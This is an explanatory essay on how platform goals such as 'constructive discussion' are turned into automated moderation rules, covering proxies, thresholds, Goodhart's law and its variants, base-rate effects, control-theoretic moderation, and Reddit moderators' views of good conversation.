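# How vague platform goals change when they become automated moderation rules

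## How a stated goal becomes an automated rule

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform removes, hides, demotes or puts behind a warning. Large platforms leave much of that work to software because their users write far more than any staff could read. A company states its goal in ordinary words, such as "healthy conversation" or "constructive discussion", but the software applies a much more exact rule. It computes a number for each post and acts on the posts whose number exceeds a fixed limit.

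A program cannot directly compute whether a post is "constructive," so someone has to choose a proxy that it can compute, and the platform then moderates users by that proxy. The proxy may serve the original goal well, but it may also cover only part of the goal or catch posts that have nothing to do with it. A proxy that works acceptably at first can work badly months later because people have learned what triggers it.

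### From goal to action

Suppose the owners of a forum where people help each other with computer trouble write on the front page that they want constructive discussion. This *stated goal* commits them to very little at this stage. They haven't said whether a correct but curt answer is constructive, or whether a joke is, and two of them might disagree.

Next, whoever writes the forum's policy picks a narrower idea, called a *construct*, to stand for the goal and defines it explicitly. She could have picked "answers that solve the asker's problem", but she picks toxicity, partly because software already exists to score it. She defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. (Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, published a very similar definition for its Perspective API, a widely used scoring tool.) Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026),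 in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, call this step systematisation and stress that it rests on assumptions that should be stated and defended. One reason is that people can't observe a construct directly. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) lists "language toxicity" and "community health" among the things that people can only infer from what they observe. Another reason is that the choice is partly moral. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that recent disputes over how to define fairness seem technical but are about values. Choosing toxicity over helpfulness is also a value judgment, because it treats rudeness as more damaging to the forum than bad advice.

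The *proxy* is the quantity that the forum measures. Here it is a toxicity score between 0 and 1, produced by a classifier, a program trained on many comments that people have labelled. The forum buys the classifier, so the decisions at this step are mostly made by the vendor's engineers, who wrote the labelling instructions, and the workers who followed them. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) describes data labellers as an invisible workforce whose job is to turn complex cultural context into a form that computers can use. The labelling instructions can end up replacing the definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's public definition required a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, while its labelling scheme accepted either one.

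An engineer then sets the *threshold* at 0.8, perhaps after an afternoon of reading comments. The raw score of a classifier like this one does not measure how severe a comment is or how many annotators would object to it, so 0.8 is only a position on the vendor's scale. Last, someone chooses the *action*, which here is to hide the comment. The forum could instead have shown the writer a warning or sent the comment to a person for review, which would have made mistakes less harmful. The proxy, threshold and action together make up the *automated rule*, which hides every comment that scores above 0.8 for toxicity, with no person deciding each case.

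Real platforms take more steps to get from a goal to a rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) traces these steps at the social network Bluesky, using material the company publishes. Bluesky's community guidelines state four principles, including "Safety First" and "Respect Others". Under these principles, Bluesky has nine main labels for individual posts. For six of them, it sends images to Hive, a commercial vendor whose classifier returns 128 scores, and an open-source rule engine compares some of those scores with fixed thresholds. A self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label, and a sexual-activity score of 0.90 or more triggers the "porn" label. Bluesky's staff therefore wrote the principles and set the thresholds, but Hive decided what counts as self-harm in an image.

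The documents already show gaps between what the labels are meant to cover and what the automated rules detect. Bluesky says its self-harm label also covers glorifying discussions and triggering stories, but a score for images will miss these when they are text. The "sexual" label is meant for suggestive content, yet its conditions include the presence of underwear. Bluesky has left the remaining three labels, "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", to human moderators, although these are the most closely related to constructive discussion. Majumdar and colleagues, who labelled 4,000 posts themselves using a shared codebook, disagreed mostly over these three.

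### Three comments

Three comments arrive on the forum's first day. The scores are invented, like the forum.

| Comment | Score | What the goal calls for | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How brave of you to answer before reading the question. Do keep trying." | 0.12 | Discourage it | Leaves it up |
| "Shit, don't run that command, it'll wipe the whole damn drive. Unmount it first." | 0.91 | Keep it | Hides it |
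| "Our favourite queer is back! We missed you." (one gay member to another) | 0.86 | Nothing | Hides it |

The first comment shows *narrowing*, where the rule covers only the easily measured part of the goal. The forum first replaced constructiveness with toxicity, so it no longer covered replies that are civil but useless. It then replaced toxicity with a score, which also misses contempt expressed without rude words, even though a sneer at a newcomer is likely to drive them out and so meets the forum's own definition of toxicity.

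The second comment shows *distortion*, where the rule rewards or punishes something other than what the goal was about. The goal was about whether people help each other, and this comment saved somebody's files, but the classifier responded to the swearing in it. As a result, the forum ranks the sneer in the first row well above the helpful comment in the second.

The third is *over-reach*, meaning that the rule affects content or people outside the scope of the goal. Two friends greeting each other are not damaging any discussion. The rule also affects members unequally, since only those who use the word for themselves and their friends will keep losing comments this way. Keller (2024), in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, uses the same word to show why moderators must adapt, because "queer" is hateful in one context and a term of pride in another. A classifier that scores each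 comment in isolation gives both uses the same score.

Distortion and over-reach overlap, and some hidden comments will count as both. The goal applied to the sweary advice, but the rule distorted it by judging the comment by the wrong property. The greeting is a case of over-reach because the goal never applied to it.

The engineer cannot fix this by moving the threshold, because that only trades one kind of mistake for another. Raising it to 0.95 would restore the second and third comments, but also the plain insult ("you moron, get off this forum"), which scores 0.93. Lowering it to 0.1 would hide the sneer, but also a large part of the forum. No threshold can hide the sneer and keep the advice, because the proxy ranks them in the wrong order, giving the sneer the lower score.

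Despite these problems, the rule is still useful. It removes plain insults within seconds, possibly before the target has read them, and on many forums plain insults may be most of what drives people away. Comparing the gains with the losses requires counting both, and Majumdar and colleagues offer a rough count for Bluesky. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the annotators agreed with every label that Bluesky's service had applied, but only 12% of the posts that broke the policy had been labelled. That percentage is uncertain because only about 27 of the posts broke the policy. A second sample gives firmer evidence of missed violations. Of 1,000 unlabelled posts chosen for their resemblance to labelled ones, 34.6% broke the policy. The annotators also found no violation in about 16% of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled. These figures combine automated labels with those applied by human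 moderators, so they don't measure the software's performance alone.

### Rules and standards

Long before classifiers existed, legal theorists distinguished a rule, which fixes in advance what is allowed ("drive no faster than 55 miles per hour"), from a standard, which states the aim and leaves the judgment to whoever handles the case ("drive safely"). The forum's software enforces a rule in place of the standard stated on its front page.

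Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains that a rule can never completely match its goal because rules generalise. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to ensure that only responsible drivers drive, but age tracks responsibility only on the whole. The rule is *under-inclusive* because it lets through cases that its purpose would stop, such as reckless seventeen-year-olds, and *over-inclusive* because it stops cases that its purpose would allow, such as fifteen-year-olds who would drive well. Similarly, "No dogs allowed" keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant and, read literally, lets in a bear. Even a rule that fits every case its author thought of may not fit one that the author could not have imagined.

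On Schauer's account, a generalisation that gives way whenever it leads to a bad result is only a rule of thumb. It becomes a rule when people *entrench* it, meaning they treat it as a reason to act even where it defeats its own purpose. Entrenchment comes in degrees. A human moderator with a rulebook can make an exception, as with the guide dog, and explain it afterwards. The forum's filter can't, so it is near the rigid end of the scale. An appeals process or a queue for human review would make the system somewhat less rigid.

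In Schauer's terms, narrowing is under-inclusion, while hiding the advice and hiding the greeting are both over-inclusion. The last two need different fixes. A classifier with better labels might learn to distinguish swearing from hostility. To avoid hiding the greeting, it would need information about who is speaking to whom, which the text alone may not provide.

A rule can be worth keeping even when it fits its goal imperfectly. In a review of *Playing by the Rules*, DeCew reports Schauer's view that over- and under-inclusive rules are "not defective", though their misfires raise the question of whether to keep or revise them. The answer depends on the rule's benefits. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two approaches. Rules typically cost more to create because someone must settle their content beforehand. Standards cost more to use because people must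 work out what a standard means before they act, and an adjudicator must work it out again for each past act. A rule is therefore most worthwhile where the same question comes up very often and one drafting effort can serve every case.

Reading every post on a large platform would take thousands of moderators. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. According to *Content Moderation Futures*, a typical commercial moderator reviews hundreds of items a day. If each moderator reviewed 500, reading every Bluesky post once would take about 7,500 people on shift every day, and Bluesky is much smaller than Facebook or YouTube.

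Keller, a former Google lawyer, says that in 2004 she handled complaints one at a time, whether from a fraternity upset about its secret handshake or a Turkish politician who wanted critical news suppressed. By the 2010s, she writes, platforms relied on a huge contract workforce spread over many countries, so a rule about something like artistic nudity had to be plain enough that every reviewer, or a piece of software, would reach the same answer. She grants that consistency is valuable, because two people who post the same picture should get the same answer, and without standard procedures outsiders can't check whether they do. But she thinks the rules never quite kept up with the variety of what people say.

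Almost any automated rule is fast and consistent, but its predictability is less certain. Kaplow argues, as part of his case for rules, that people follow a rule more closely when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do. A driver can check a speedometer, but a forum member sees neither the score nor the threshold. The rule is therefore nearly opaque to members, even though staff can predict how it will apply.

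Platforms have also tried to get a better fit by adding detail. Kaplow treats this as a separate choice, since a rule can be simple or complicated. By Majumdar and colleagues' count, Bluesky's policy runs to about 3,000 words, X's to 9,400, TikTok's to 10,600 and Meta's to 26,300. Length has not settled everything. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), which concerns communities on Reddit, notes that written norms and rules both remain abstract, and that the criteria behind actual decisions often stay vague or implicit. (Giving the whole written policy to a language model and asking it to judge each post, or policy-as-prompt, is a recent attempt to do without the fixed score.)

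### Translation error and Goodhart drift

The rule misclassified all three comments on the first day, before any member had heard of a threshold. A mismatch between goal and measure that exists before anyone optimises or adapts is a *translation error*. *Goodhart drift* is a mismatch that grows because the platform selects posts by the measure or tunes its systems to it, or because users change what they write in response.

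The second term comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry on the law (2015) that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

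Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an article about the auditing of British universities, where national bodies had begun to scrutinise teaching, research and administration. Audit, she wrote, "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Her claim is broader than Goodhart's, which concerned statistical relationships and described only a tendency. The blog essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that, given his job at the Bank of England, Goodhart could hardly have been arguing against targets in general. His narrower claim is safer to apply to moderation. Later theorists have divided Goodhart's law into four variants with different mechanisms.

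According to Goodhart's entry, announcing a target gives both the people under control and the authorities a reason to change their behaviour. The people under control have a reason to adjust to the target. The authorities have a reason to show that they met it, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation to claim success. Either response can move a platform away from its original goal. In Keller's example of the second, when managers judge moderators by turnaround time, rules that take one click to enforce may get priority over rules that take several.

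Two medical cases in Thomas and Uminsky (2020), *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, show the difference between error and drift more clearly than most moderation cases do. In the first, researchers found that accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors of stroke in medical records. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, had the tests and received the billing code, rather than who had had a stroke, so the model had largely identified people who use health care a lot. This error was there from the start, and nobody had gamed anything. In the second case, English hospitals in the 2000s had to meet a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled operations to free up staff, left patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients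 being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. The survey has errors of its own, but the hospitals' tactics are documented, and they would have had little reason to use them without the target.

Drift on the forum might begin when members who enjoy belittling others notice that comments are hidden for their vocabulary and start writing in the manner of the first comment. The owners might put the average toxicity score on a dashboard and praise the team when it falls. If the team responds by lowering the threshold to 0.6, the average falls again, and sneers make up a larger share of the comments that remain. Members may also adapt as the owners hoped, since someone who drops the insults to get past the filter may drop some of the hostility too.

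The gap between the goal and the rule can also widen without drift, because words may change meaning for reasons unrelated to the filter, or a vendor may retrain its classifier without telling customers. To separate the causes, the forum would need people to judge a sample of comments against the stated goal at launch and compare their judgments with the rule's results. Any disagreement at launch is translation error. Repeating the test on a new sample a year later would show whether the gap has grown. To attribute that growth to the rule, the forum would also need a comparison, such as a section of the site where the same classifier scored comments but hid none.

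## What the theory of proxies predicts

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms that break a statistical relationship when someone uses it for control, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Goodhart had not explained how the relationship breaks. They imagine someone who cannot observe the goal they care about, and so selects every case whose proxy reaches a threshold. An automated moderation rule selects comments in the same way and then removes them.

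### Four ways for a proxy to fail

An imperfect score is enough to cause *regressional* failure. Suppose a forum sorts a day's comments by toxicity score and hides the highest. Some of the hidden comments are very hostile, while others are fairly hostile and were overrated by the classifier. The hidden comments are therefore less hostile, on average, than their scores suggest. If scores and real hostility follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9, comments that score three standard deviations above the mean will be, on average, only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in hostility.

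Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is the mildest of the four. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone. The paper proposes correcting for it with Bayes' rule, which lets anyone who knows how noisy a score is discount it accordingly. A platform could use that discount to report accurately how hostile its removed comments are. The discount would change which comments are removed only if the classifier is noisier for some kinds of comment than for others. Otherwise, it shrinks every score by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

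In the *extremal* variant, the proxy tracks the goal at the proxy's ordinary values but not at its extreme ones. This may have happened on 28 June 2020, when YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content and restored it within 24 hours without saying what had been wrong. Radić suspected that talk of black against white had set off a filter. *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2020) tested whether ordinary classifiers make that mistake by running two hate-speech classifiers, one trained on Twitter posts and one on posts from a white supremacist forum, on 681,995 comments from five YouTube chess channels. The classifiers flagged 1.25% and 0.43% of the comments. Human annotators read 1,000 of the flagged comments and found that 82.4% were false alarms, including one that called White's attack on Black "brutal", while 11.9% were hate speech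 and the rest were unclear.

Both classifiers left about 99% of the chess comments alone, so they look harmless across the whole collection. The problem is mostly in the small high-scoring group, the only comments a removal rule affects. The study can't show what happened to Radić's channel because it didn't test YouTube's own system. It is also an example of translation error, because the classifiers were applied to a kind of talk that their training data did not cover.

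*Causal* failure begins when the people in charge act on the proxy. A forum's staff might notice that newcomers stay longer in threads with low toxicity scores, and set the software to replace every swear word with asterisks. Scores would fall across the site, but if contempt was driving the newcomers away, they would keep leaving. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who alters pupils' marks. A less obvious version involves a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising chatbots against a learned score, uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the score may come to reward length, and selecting on it then yields longer answers of no higher quality. A platform that promoted long comments as "constructive" would run the same risk.

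*Adversarial* failure requires other people with aims of their own. Suppose a platform hides any post that collects twenty abuse reports. The number of reports may have tracked abuse quite well while nothing depended on it, but now a group that wants to silence a critic has a reason to find twenty people. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this to Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's claim that people will corrupt a quantitative indicator more, the more decisions rest on it. They use a separate name, the cobra effect, for cases where the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A forum that gave badges for upheld abuse reports might find members picking quarrels in order to report them. (Users who reword their posts to get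 past a filter belong under this heading too.)

Staff can look for regressional and extremal failures by having people check the rule's decisions on old comments. This check is much less useful for finding causal and adversarial failures, because the people who wrote those comments were not yet responding to the rule.

### How selection magnifies error

The four categories give no sizes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how bad the problem gets in a very simple model:

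M = G + ξ

G is the true goal, M is the measure that stands in for it, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. One of their examples is science, where G would be how good a scientist someone is and M the number of citations. Three more symbols describe how good the measure is and how hard someone leans on it:

- ρ (rho) is the correlation between M and G across all cases.
- ε (epsilon) is the noise-to-signal ratio, the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. If ξ is independent of G, then ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).
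- α (alpha) is the fraction of cases selected, counting from the highest M downwards.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that, as α shrinks, the change in the correlation between M and G *within* the selected group depends on how often very large errors occur.

If both G and ξ follow normal distributions, the correlation within the group goes to zero, but slowly. For small α, it is roughly 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))). Going from the top 1% to the top 0.01% doubles the logarithm, so the correlation falls only by a factor of about 1.4. The average G among the selected cases keeps rising as α shrinks.

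The correlation can turn negative, however, if ξ follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under the normal curve. For example, if G lies between 0 and 1, the selection threshold is M = 2, and the density of ξ falls off as 1/x^3.5, then errors above a given size x exceed it by x/1.5 on average. A case with G = 0.2 needs an error of at least 1.8 to be selected. Such errors exceed 1.8 by 1.2 on average, so the case's expected score once selected is 3.2. A case with G = 0.8 needs an error of at least 1.2. Such errors exceed 1.2 by 0.8 on average, so its expected score is 2.8. Among selected cases, the worse ones therefore score higher on average. As the threshold rises further, the average G of the selected group falls back towards the population average.

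El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the heavy-tailed case that selecting a fraction smaller than α = √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counter-productive. For normal errors, they give a much looser limit, α = exp(−1/(2ε²)), above which the measure remains useful. The table lists values for both limits.

| Correlation over all cases | Smallest safe selection if errors are heavy-tailed | Smallest safe selection if errors are normal |
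|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | top 48% | top 12% |
| 0.99 | top 14% | about 1 case in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | top 1% | no practical limit |

Knowing the correlation alone is almost useless for deciding how strict to be, because the answer also depends on how the error is distributed. A correlation of 0.99 would be excellent for a classifier, and under normal error it is more than enough for any selection a platform could make. If the error is heavy-tailed, however, it supports selecting only about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

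The rule of thumb depends on strong assumptions. The error must be independent of the goal, and the goal must be bounded, so that no case can be good enough to outweigh a huge error. The main calculation spreads the goal evenly between 0 and 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also examine an unbounded goal that follows a power law, as the error does. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest-scoring cases. If the error has the much heavier tail, the harm still occurs, but far later. In their plotted example, following the rule of thumb would mean stopping at about 1 case in 256, while the damage starts at around 1 in 4 million.

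### What this means for a removal rule

In a removal rule, G is the real harm of a comment, M is its toxicity score, ξ is the classifier's error (positive when it overestimates the harm), and α is the share of comments removed. A high G is bad for readers, but the platform wants the comments it removes to have a high G.

Raising the threshold shrinks α. With normal errors, this makes removals more accurate, as engineers usually expect, but it may not if the largest scoring errors are at the top of the scale. Suppose 1,000 comments score above 0.8 and 600 of them are harmful. Of the 1,000, 300 score above 0.95, but only 150 of those are harmful, because friendly uses of slurs and quotations of other people's abuse get some of the highest scores. Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 spares 250 harmless comments but also leaves up 450 harmful ones, so the harmful share of removals drops from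 60% to 50%.

The rule of thumb is not suitable for setting a threshold. The theorem does not strictly apply to raw toxicity scores, because they stop at 1 and a power law has no upper limit. A platform may also care little whether the score still ranks comments correctly *within* the removed group. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang give ξ an exponential distribution, which is between the normal and the power law, the correlation at the top falls to exactly zero, yet the average G of the selected cases stays on a plateau close to its maximum if the overall error is small. A removal rule in that position would work well, and its score would be useless only for deciding which of the removed comments deserve a harsher penalty, such as a ban.

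How errors behave near the top of a real toxicity scale is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had four open language models complete 30,000 prompts each and scored the results with Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier. The texts that scored above 0.995 included a violent threat in a piece of fiction, a football fan's rant about a losing season, and a scene in which passengers swear at a driver. Their scores were within 0.003 of one another. Moving a threshold within that range would separate texts by differences that have little to do with harm.

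Zhou's scores seemed to have a very heavy tail when fitted directly. The tail disappeared after Zhou applied the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the crowded ends of the scale so that 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The bunching of scores just below 1 had therefore produced the heavy tail. Zhou also cites Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. These findings are mildly reassuring, but Zhou examined the scores and not their errors. Measuring the errors would have required someone to rate the real harm of each text. The texts also came from language models rather than from users.

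*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which concerns general-purpose AI, is more pessimistic about measurement. It argues that nobody can define the true goal mathematically, so nobody can measure the tail of ξ or predict when optimisation will start to do damage. This seems too strong for moderation. People can't define a harmful comment mathematically, but they can read a comment and give an opinion on it, and a platform can ask several people.

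*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes how to build a calibration curve. Researchers have people label comments from every score band, including extra ones from the sparse high bands, then plot the share of each band that is really toxic. If the curve bends down at the right-hand end, the strictest thresholds are flagging the wrong comments. Two common ways of drawing the curve, isotonic regression and Platt scaling, normally assume that it only rises, so they would hide a downturn that plain averages for each band would show.

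### When the error depends on the goal

It is hard to defend the assumption that ξ and G are independent for a toxicity score. If harm and score both run from 0 to 1, the classifier can overrate a harmless comment by up to 1, but it can overrate a comment with a true harm of 0.9 by at most 0.1. The largest possible overratings can therefore occur only on the least harmful comments.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and classifies results by the average goal among selected cases as well as the correlation. The result is *benign* if the measure stops being informative at the top but the average goal still rises to its maximum. For a removal rule, this means that the removed comments become more harmful on average as the threshold gets stricter, although the score can no longer rank them. The result is *weak* if the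 average goal stays below its maximum, so that some removed comments are harmless however strict the threshold. It is *strong* if the average goal falls to its minimum, which means that the strictest thresholds remove the least harmful comments.

When goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the result stays benign and that dependence between the two changes only the rate of improvement. If a is the variance of the goal G, b is the variance of the error ξ and c is their covariance, each point added to a high threshold raises the average goal by about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, that is 0.8 of a point if the two are independent, 0.71 if c = 0.25, and a full point if c = −0.25. Errors negatively correlated with the goal can therefore help here, because a case must score higher on the goal to reach the threshold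 despite them.

With heavy-tailed errors, the same general kind of dependence can do severe damage to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which errors tend to be larger when the goal is smaller. Selecting for a high M then mostly finds cases with huge errors and a tiny G, so the average goal falls towards zero, its minimum. Oddly, it falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by four if the exponent that governs the tail is 3, and by eight if it is 4, which gives a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already proved a worse result with another construction, in which the goal falls without limit even though the error averages zero at every value of the goal.

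These results are existence proofs built on chosen distributions, and nobody has shown that any classifier's errors are distributed that way. Even so, an audit should check whether a particular kind of harmless comment attracts the largest errors, because an average error rate or a correlation over all comments would miss this. If the forum whose filter hid a friendly greeting between two gay members raised its threshold, such greetings could become a larger share of what the filter hides.

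### Base rates

Most of the comments a rule removes can be harmless even without heavy tails or the other effects this theory describes. For example, a platform might have 1,000,000 comments, 1% of them harmful, and a rule that catches 90% of the harmful comments and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The rule removes 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful comments and 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so only 31% of the removed comments are harmful.

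A 2% error rate sounds small, but harmless comments outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. In general, if p is the harmful share of all comments, r the share of harmful comments caught and f the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged, the harmful share of removals is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

To bring that share up to 90% while still catching 90% of the harmful comments, the platform would have to cut wrong flags from 2% to about 0.1%. Overall accuracy hides this difficulty, because the rule above is right on 97.9% of comments and a rule that removed nothing would be right on 99%.

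The rule still cuts the harmful share of the comments left up from 1% to about 0.1%, which readers might well notice. Whether that justifies acting wrongly on 19,800 comments depends partly on what the action is.

This is translation error and involves no drift, since the 19,800 wrong removals would occur on the first day.

The share of removals that are justified depends heavily on how common harm is. Wu and Resnick used crdworkers' labels to correct the Perspective API's scores, and estimated that 7.75% of comments on news topics in 2022 were toxic on Reddit, 9.39% on Twitter and 12.93% on YouTube. If a rule again catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly removes 2% of the rest, about 79% of its removals would be justified at Reddit's rate and 87% at YouTube's. This assumes that the rule's error rates stay the same across platforms, and the chess comments suggest they may not. The labels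 were needed because uncorrected scores can give the wrong rate. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, 20% of the items were positive, but adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave an estimate of nearly 40%.

The share of removals that are justified can fall even when the rule is as accurate as before. Suppose harmful comments on the platform fall from 1% to 0.2%. With unchanged error rates, the rule now removes 1,800 harmful comments and 19,960 harmless ones, so only 8% of removals are justified. Staff who tracked only that percentage would wrongly conclude that the rule had become less accurate. To detect drift, they need to track both the share of harmful comments the rule removes (90%) and the share of harmless comments it removes (2%).

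### Steering several properties at once

These calculations treat the comments as fixed, but a platform's software also changes what people do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tested 100,000 versions of a toy recommender system with a measure whose only error was to underestimate how quickly users come to prefer what the system shows them. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. They offer this only as a sign that feedback can produce large errors that a test on fixed data would miss, not as evidence about real platforms.

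One response is to build the feedback into the rule. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, published in September, borrow the mathematics that engineers use to keep a machine near a desired state. A thermostat is the simplest case: it measures the temperature, compares it with the target and adjusts the heating. Their moderator does this with three properties of a whole platform:

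- harmfulness, the sum of the harm scores of all posts;
- activity, the number of posts;
- engagement, the response that posts receive from other users.

At each step the software compares every property with its target and computes a loss, the square of the relative gap, so a 10% gap gives a loss of 0.01. It adds a penalty for disproportionate actions, such as banning someone over a mild remark. For each post it then chooses between doing nothing, warning the user, demoting the post, removing it and banning the user. Tessa and colleagues calibrated the assumed effect of each action from earlier studies of real platforms. They assume, for example, that a warning reduces a user's later harmfulness by 10% on average, while a removal reduces both later harmfulness and activity by 20%.

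They built two controllers. The first, model predictive control (MPC), estimates the consequences of each action over the next 50 steps and selects the one with the lowest expected loss. The second, proportional-integral-derivative control (PID), sets the strength of the intervention based on the current gap, the gap accumulated so far and the latest change in it. They tested both in a simulation of 10,000 artificial users over 100 steps, repeated ten times. The harmfulness target corresponded to an average of 0.3 per post, and the targets for activity and engagement were their levels without moderation. One scenario was calm, and in the other an outside event made users temporarily more hostile. The table gives the total loss, including the penalty for disproportion, so lower is better.

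| Moderator | Calm platform | Surge of hostility |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.621 | 1.565 |
| Remove every post above 0.7 | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Removal with an adjustable threshold | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| Harsher action for more harmful posts | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| MPC controller | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| PID controller | 0.065 | 0.661 |

On the calm platform, the fixed removal rule met the harmfulness target but still did worse than no moderation, because it reduced activity and engagement. The controllers intervened more often but more gently. MPC took about 71,600 actions per run, compared with 40,900 for fixed removal, and never banned anyone. PID left harmfulness slightly above the target but did less damage to the other measures. After the surge, PID restored activity and engagement much better than the other moderators.

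Fixed removal did poorly in large part because Tessa and colleagues gave harmfulness, activity and engagement equal weight in the scoring. If harmfulness counted for 1.2 times as much as each of the others, their own figures would put fixed removal ahead of no moderation on the calm platform. A change of that size would not reverse the controllers' lead, but the controllers were also designed to minimize the same loss that the comparison used to score them.

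A larger limit is that the simulation has no ξ, so it cannot show how a controller would behave with a faulty proxy. Every post carries a harm score that resembles the output of a toxicity classifier, and the simulation treats that score as the harm itself. The controllers also know how likely each action is to have each effect. The effects are permanent and add up, users do not influence one another, and nobody learns to tailor posts to the score. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge most of these simplifications and outline how a later version could learn the effects of its actions as it runs.

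The approach does avoid the problem in one respect. A controller holds a number near a target rather than pushing it as far as it will go, so it is less likely to reach the extreme region where El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results become unfavorable. It also accounts for the loss of ordinary participation, which a removal rule leaves out.

The remaining problem is how to choose the properties, targets and weights. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not determine what a platform should pursue. None of their three properties is "healthy conversation", and the engagement target is an awkward proxy for any part of it. In the simulation, posts attract more engagement as they become more harmful, up to a point that varies between users. Total engagement on the unmoderated platform therefore includes engagement with hostile posts, and the controller uses that total as its target.

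Adding more properties would not by itself fix a bad score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that averaging several measures of the same goal reduces the typical error if the errors are independent, though the average stays as heavy-tailed as its worst component. Activity and engagement do not measure harm, so they can't correct the harm score this way. If members replaced insults with polite contempt, measured harmfulness would fall to its target and the controller would intervene less. Tessa and colleagues' simulation could test this if the controllers received a noisy score, users could adapt to that score, and the loss were computed from the harm it was supposed to measure.

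## What moderators say good conversation is

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the goal as a single letter, G, and leave open what it contains. A platform has to be more specific, because nobody can tell how well a score fits "constructive discussion" without some idea of what such discussion consists of. On Reddit, volunteer moderators work this out every day. The site has many thousands of communities, or subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and moderators. Researchers have asked these moderators and ordinary members what they want from a conversation.

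### Civility, reasons and bad faith

Heitmayer (2026), in *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model*, analyses interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversee 123 subreddits. The article compares their answers with deliberative theory, a body of political thought about how people should argue when they have something to settle together. In that theory, a discussion is good if it follows the norms of civility, rationality (giving reasons for what you say) and an equal chance for everyone to take part. But people routinely break these norms, even in discussions that turn out well.

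Heitmayer analysed the interviews in three ways. The first was topic modelling, a statistical technique that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, which gave an overview of what the moderators talked about. The moderators treated quality as "motivated practice", roughly meaning that they looked at what people were doing in a discussion and why. The second analysis compared their answers with the theory's norms. The moderators mostly agreed with the theory about civility and rationality but departed from it on equality. The third analysis was abductive, meaning that it worked backwards from this surprising result to an explanation. It concluded that moderators give priority to excluding people who act in "bad faith" and accept some loss of equality to do so.

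Heitmayer defines "bad faith" as repeatedly refusing to repair one's breaches of the norms, a definition based on conduct rather than motives, which a moderator can't see. The idea of norm repair comes from Goddard's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Assessing the quality of online dialogue*. Reddit moderators interviewed for the thesis said they worried less about a breach than about the intention behind it, and that a warning was one way to find out what it was.

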